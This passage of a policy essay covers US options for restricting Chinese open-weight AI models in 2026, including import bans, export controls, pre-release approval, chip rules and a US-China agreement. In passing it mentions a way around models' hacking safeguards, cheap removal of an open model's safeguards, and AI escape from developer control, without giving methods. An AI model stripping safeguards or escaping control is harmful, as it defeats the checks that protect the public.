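The penalties for importing come from export-control law. A person who wilfully broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and violations that were not wilful would carry civil penalties. TechInformed reported that the bill would prohibit individual Americans from downloading models such as R1, with fines of up to $100 million for companies, but the $100 million figure applies to the ban on joint research.

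The import ban also might not cover every download. The bill doesn't define importation, and an American who copies R1 from an American server arguably imports nothing, because somebody else brought the file into the country. No clause prohibits holding weights or giving them to a neighbour. The bill has no provision for detecting downloads and leaves the details to regulations that the Commerce Department would have had 90 days to write.

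Senator Josh Hawley argues in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that every dollar and "gig of data" that flows into Chinese AI will ultimately be used against the United States. The concern about data, like the Italian order against DeepSeek, applies to DeepSeek's app but not its weights. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, object that Hawley's bill could stifle innovation and damage the technical lead it was meant to protect. The bill has not advanced past introduction, according to *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on the tracker PolicyRisk.

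### Washington after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 scored close to the best American models and cost much less. Within days, officials in Washington were again discussing restrictions they had considered and dropped the year before.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* lists the measures that the administration considered in 2025:

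- The Commerce Department could have put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which requires a licence for dealings with them.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could have published a warning about Chinese AI companies.
- An executive order could have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
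- Commerce drafted rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four. Some of them had left by July 2026, and K3 strengthened the argument of those who remained. Just Security reports that officials also floated declaring a national emergency, which would let the president restrict transactions involving Chinese models.

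The Entity List would probably have achieved less than this debate suggests. It mainly restricts what Americans may export to a listed company. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also called Z.ai, is already on it, yet the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models. In July Hugging Face used a Zhipu model to investigate a break-in at its site. A listing can discourage a cautious company from dealing with a developer, but it doesn't remove files the developer has already given away.

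Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials justified the restrictions partly by accusing Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Fable 5 had come out too late to matter much. If true, the accusation would be a reason to punish Moonshot, but it would not make K3 more dangerous to use.

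The industry answered with its open letter, which PPC Land reports had 77 signatories on 24 July. Its signatories asked that American developers keep access to open models already available worldwide, with "proportionate safeguards". Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells the chips that people use to run such models. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, though OpenAI and Google later signed the letter.

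In August the White House agreed on a framework under which companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework leaves out open models and explicitly does not restrict them once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that officials were still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models.

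### What has happened since August

No American law or order banned Chinese weights between August and early December 2026. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes procurement bans, technical defences by American companies and support for domestic rivals. The House committee's November report likewise recommends an American open-weight initiative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

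These measures are mostly about commercial use, and their supporters are mainly worried about dependence on China. A good American alternative could reduce that dependence more than a ban would. The House committee found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. An American model with the same advantages would win many of those customers without any enforcement. It would not prevent misuse, because criminals could use it too.

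### Who is asking for a ban

Hardly anyone influential in the debate openly supports banning all open-weight models. In August, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral and that he knew of none campaigning mainly for a ban. Some propose rules that open models could not meet, but they treat this as a side effect.

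Alexander is neutral too, although he doubts that open weights can last. He thinks governments hate preparing for threats and overreact once something happens. If criminals use an open model for a damaging hack or a small biological attack, he expects a ban to follow quickly. He thinks campaigning for one now would use up political goodwill that safety advocates need for the risk of a hostile superintelligence, which might come without warning. He estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, which leaves some time to prepare. He concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the first AI-assisted attack might be a very large one.

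The timing he expects would be the worst for enforcement. By the time a disaster showed that a model was dangerous, its weights would already be on many disks, and a new ban could do little except restrict its successors. A frightened public would also be more willing to accept device searches or a VPN ban than it is today.

Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign the industry letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and considers models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That fear applies whether or not the model has open weights, since the most dangerous one might be secret. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks,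 for which he thinks open weights are potentially riskier because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Critics see these measures as an indirect ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic would benefit if its cheapest competitors disappeared. Its position also leaves open what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If the developer could publish it anyway, the tests would achieve little. If not, the policy would ban the weights of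 particular models, as MacCarthy openly recommends.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued against such controls in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He says nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer, so the only way to prevent misuse is to limit the public to a restricted service. Only a few companies and officials would then have the full model. Howard expects that others would try to steal it or train their own, and that a state would have to monitor personal computers to stop them. He quotes Yo Shavit, who had studied monitoring devices in chips, calling enforcement on that scale "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

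Howard would regulate harmful uses instead, secure places such as chemical laboratories, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. His warning about surveillance holds for strict enforcement but not for a ban on commercial use, which needs no access to home computers. He also expected volunteers to train large models by linking their gaming machines, but the strongest open models of 2026 have come from companies with large computing clusters. Punishing harmful use is also a weak remedy for a pandemic, because the damage is done before any trial.

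### Speech law in the United States

The First Amendment would restrict a weight ban in different ways depending on the ban's purpose. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the source code of encryption programs is protected speech. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting or linking to a program that unlocked DVDs. That court agreed that code is speech but found that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

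A ban on models that help people make weapons would resemble the DVD case. The argument for protecting weights is also weaker than the argument for protecting source code, because people write and read source code, while weights are produced by training and nobody can read them like a text. Publishers could still argue that releasing a model communicates research, and that other scientists need the weights to check it.

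A ban based on a model's opinions would be much harder to defend in court. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* criticizes Chinese models for denying the Tiananmen Square massacre and presenting Beijing's territorial claims as fact. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, but it relied on the app's collection of data from its 170 million American users, and weights on an American's own computer collect no data for China.

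Congress exempted "informational materials" from the emergency powers that officials suggested using in July. In 2020, federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Model weights may or may not qualify as informational materials. A new statute such as Hawley's would avoid the exemption but would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Rules on government purchases raise the fewest objections, since the government can usually choose what software it buys.

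MacCarthy's comparison with child abuse material is weaker legally than logically. The Supreme Court places that material outside the First Amendment and has allowed states to punish private possession of it. The Court has made no such exception for software with both good and bad uses.

### Cutting off access at the provider

Closed models are much easier to control. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Lawfare, which calls the order the first American export control on an AI model, the department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody (Khawam 2026, *How Export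 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

A single letter to Anthropic therefore ended access worldwide, without a filter or a VPN ban, because the company had kept the weights. But the order was so broad that it also cut off Americans, whom it was not meant to affect. A narrower order would require providers to verify their customers' identities, much as real-name registration does in China.

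Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. The Next Web reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order. Fable was in use again by August. The day after the order, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could run it without borders. Z.ai must have planned the release earlier, but the timing helped its marketing.

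The order also reduced trust in the United States. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that treating allies like adversaries pushes them to build their own AI. He counts about 135 publicly funded projects of this kind in 46 countries. Many of them began before June, so the order can't be their main cause. Some may still produce open weights that no American order can reach.

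### Approval before release

The government could apply the same control to open models if it reviewed them before their developers published anything. As of early December, Congress had three serious bills before it that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before any advanced model's release.

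Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control (The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026)). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

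Approval before release would bind American developers of open models, such as Meta and Nvidia, but not Chinese ones, such as Moonshot and Z.ai. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. It cites a British government estimate from July that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The House committee reports a similar gap. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

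MacCarthy and *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would extend the tests to foreign developers as a condition of selling in the United States. China already requires companies to pass its own content checks before they offer a model to the public, so it could hardly object in principle. Moonshot would have a reason to cooperate because it wants American customers. The condition would have much less effect on a developer that gave its weights away and didn't care about American revenue.

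### Controlling chips and data centres

Another approach is to make it harder for foreign companies to train strong models. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to other companies' data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, and required licences for five more countries. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips remotely, since earlier rules had concentrated on shipments. US officials say Moonshot used a cluster in Thailand. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the rule and American companies' defences against distillation threaten methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

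Chip controls could therefore reduce the number of strong models that anyone publishes. They can't affect models that are already public, or small ones that need few chips to train. China also makes its own chips, though fewer and less efficient ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls, which it says miss their aims and have serious unintended costs. It argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to prevent misuse. That is plausible for cloud companies, which could refuse to run a banned model as large as K3, but no such firm is involved when people run a model on their own machines.

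### An agreement with China

China's government is best placed to stop the publication of Chinese weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could do it, by law or by other means, and infers that officials have not yet judged any release unacceptably risky. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users, and they undercut American rivals on price while the United States restricts China's access to chips. In a July speech, Xi Jinping praised open source and also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

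Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind about open releases, because the state already monitors the platforms where they would have to organise. A major cyberattack traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that such a model could help create a pathogen, might change it. Officials may think they have time, since Chinese models trail American ones by about six months and any unexpected danger should appear in the United States first. Even then, Beijing might prefer to require better safeguards instead of ending open releases.

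MacCarthy thinks a narrow agreement on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control is feasible. The two countries already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible, because China would be a victim too. An agreement not to publish certain models would be unusually easy to monitor, because anyone can see when a model is published. A secret transfer or a theft would be much harder to detect.

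China might restrict its models without any agreement. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced ones. Companies may also restrict their models on their own. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its paid service earlier in 2026, then went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

Developers elsewhere would still be free to publish weights. Mistral, a French company, releases open weights, and in June the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model it built on Qwen. An agreement would have to include many more countries as the cost of training falls. It would also be too late to prevent the release of K3, whose weights have been public since 27 July.
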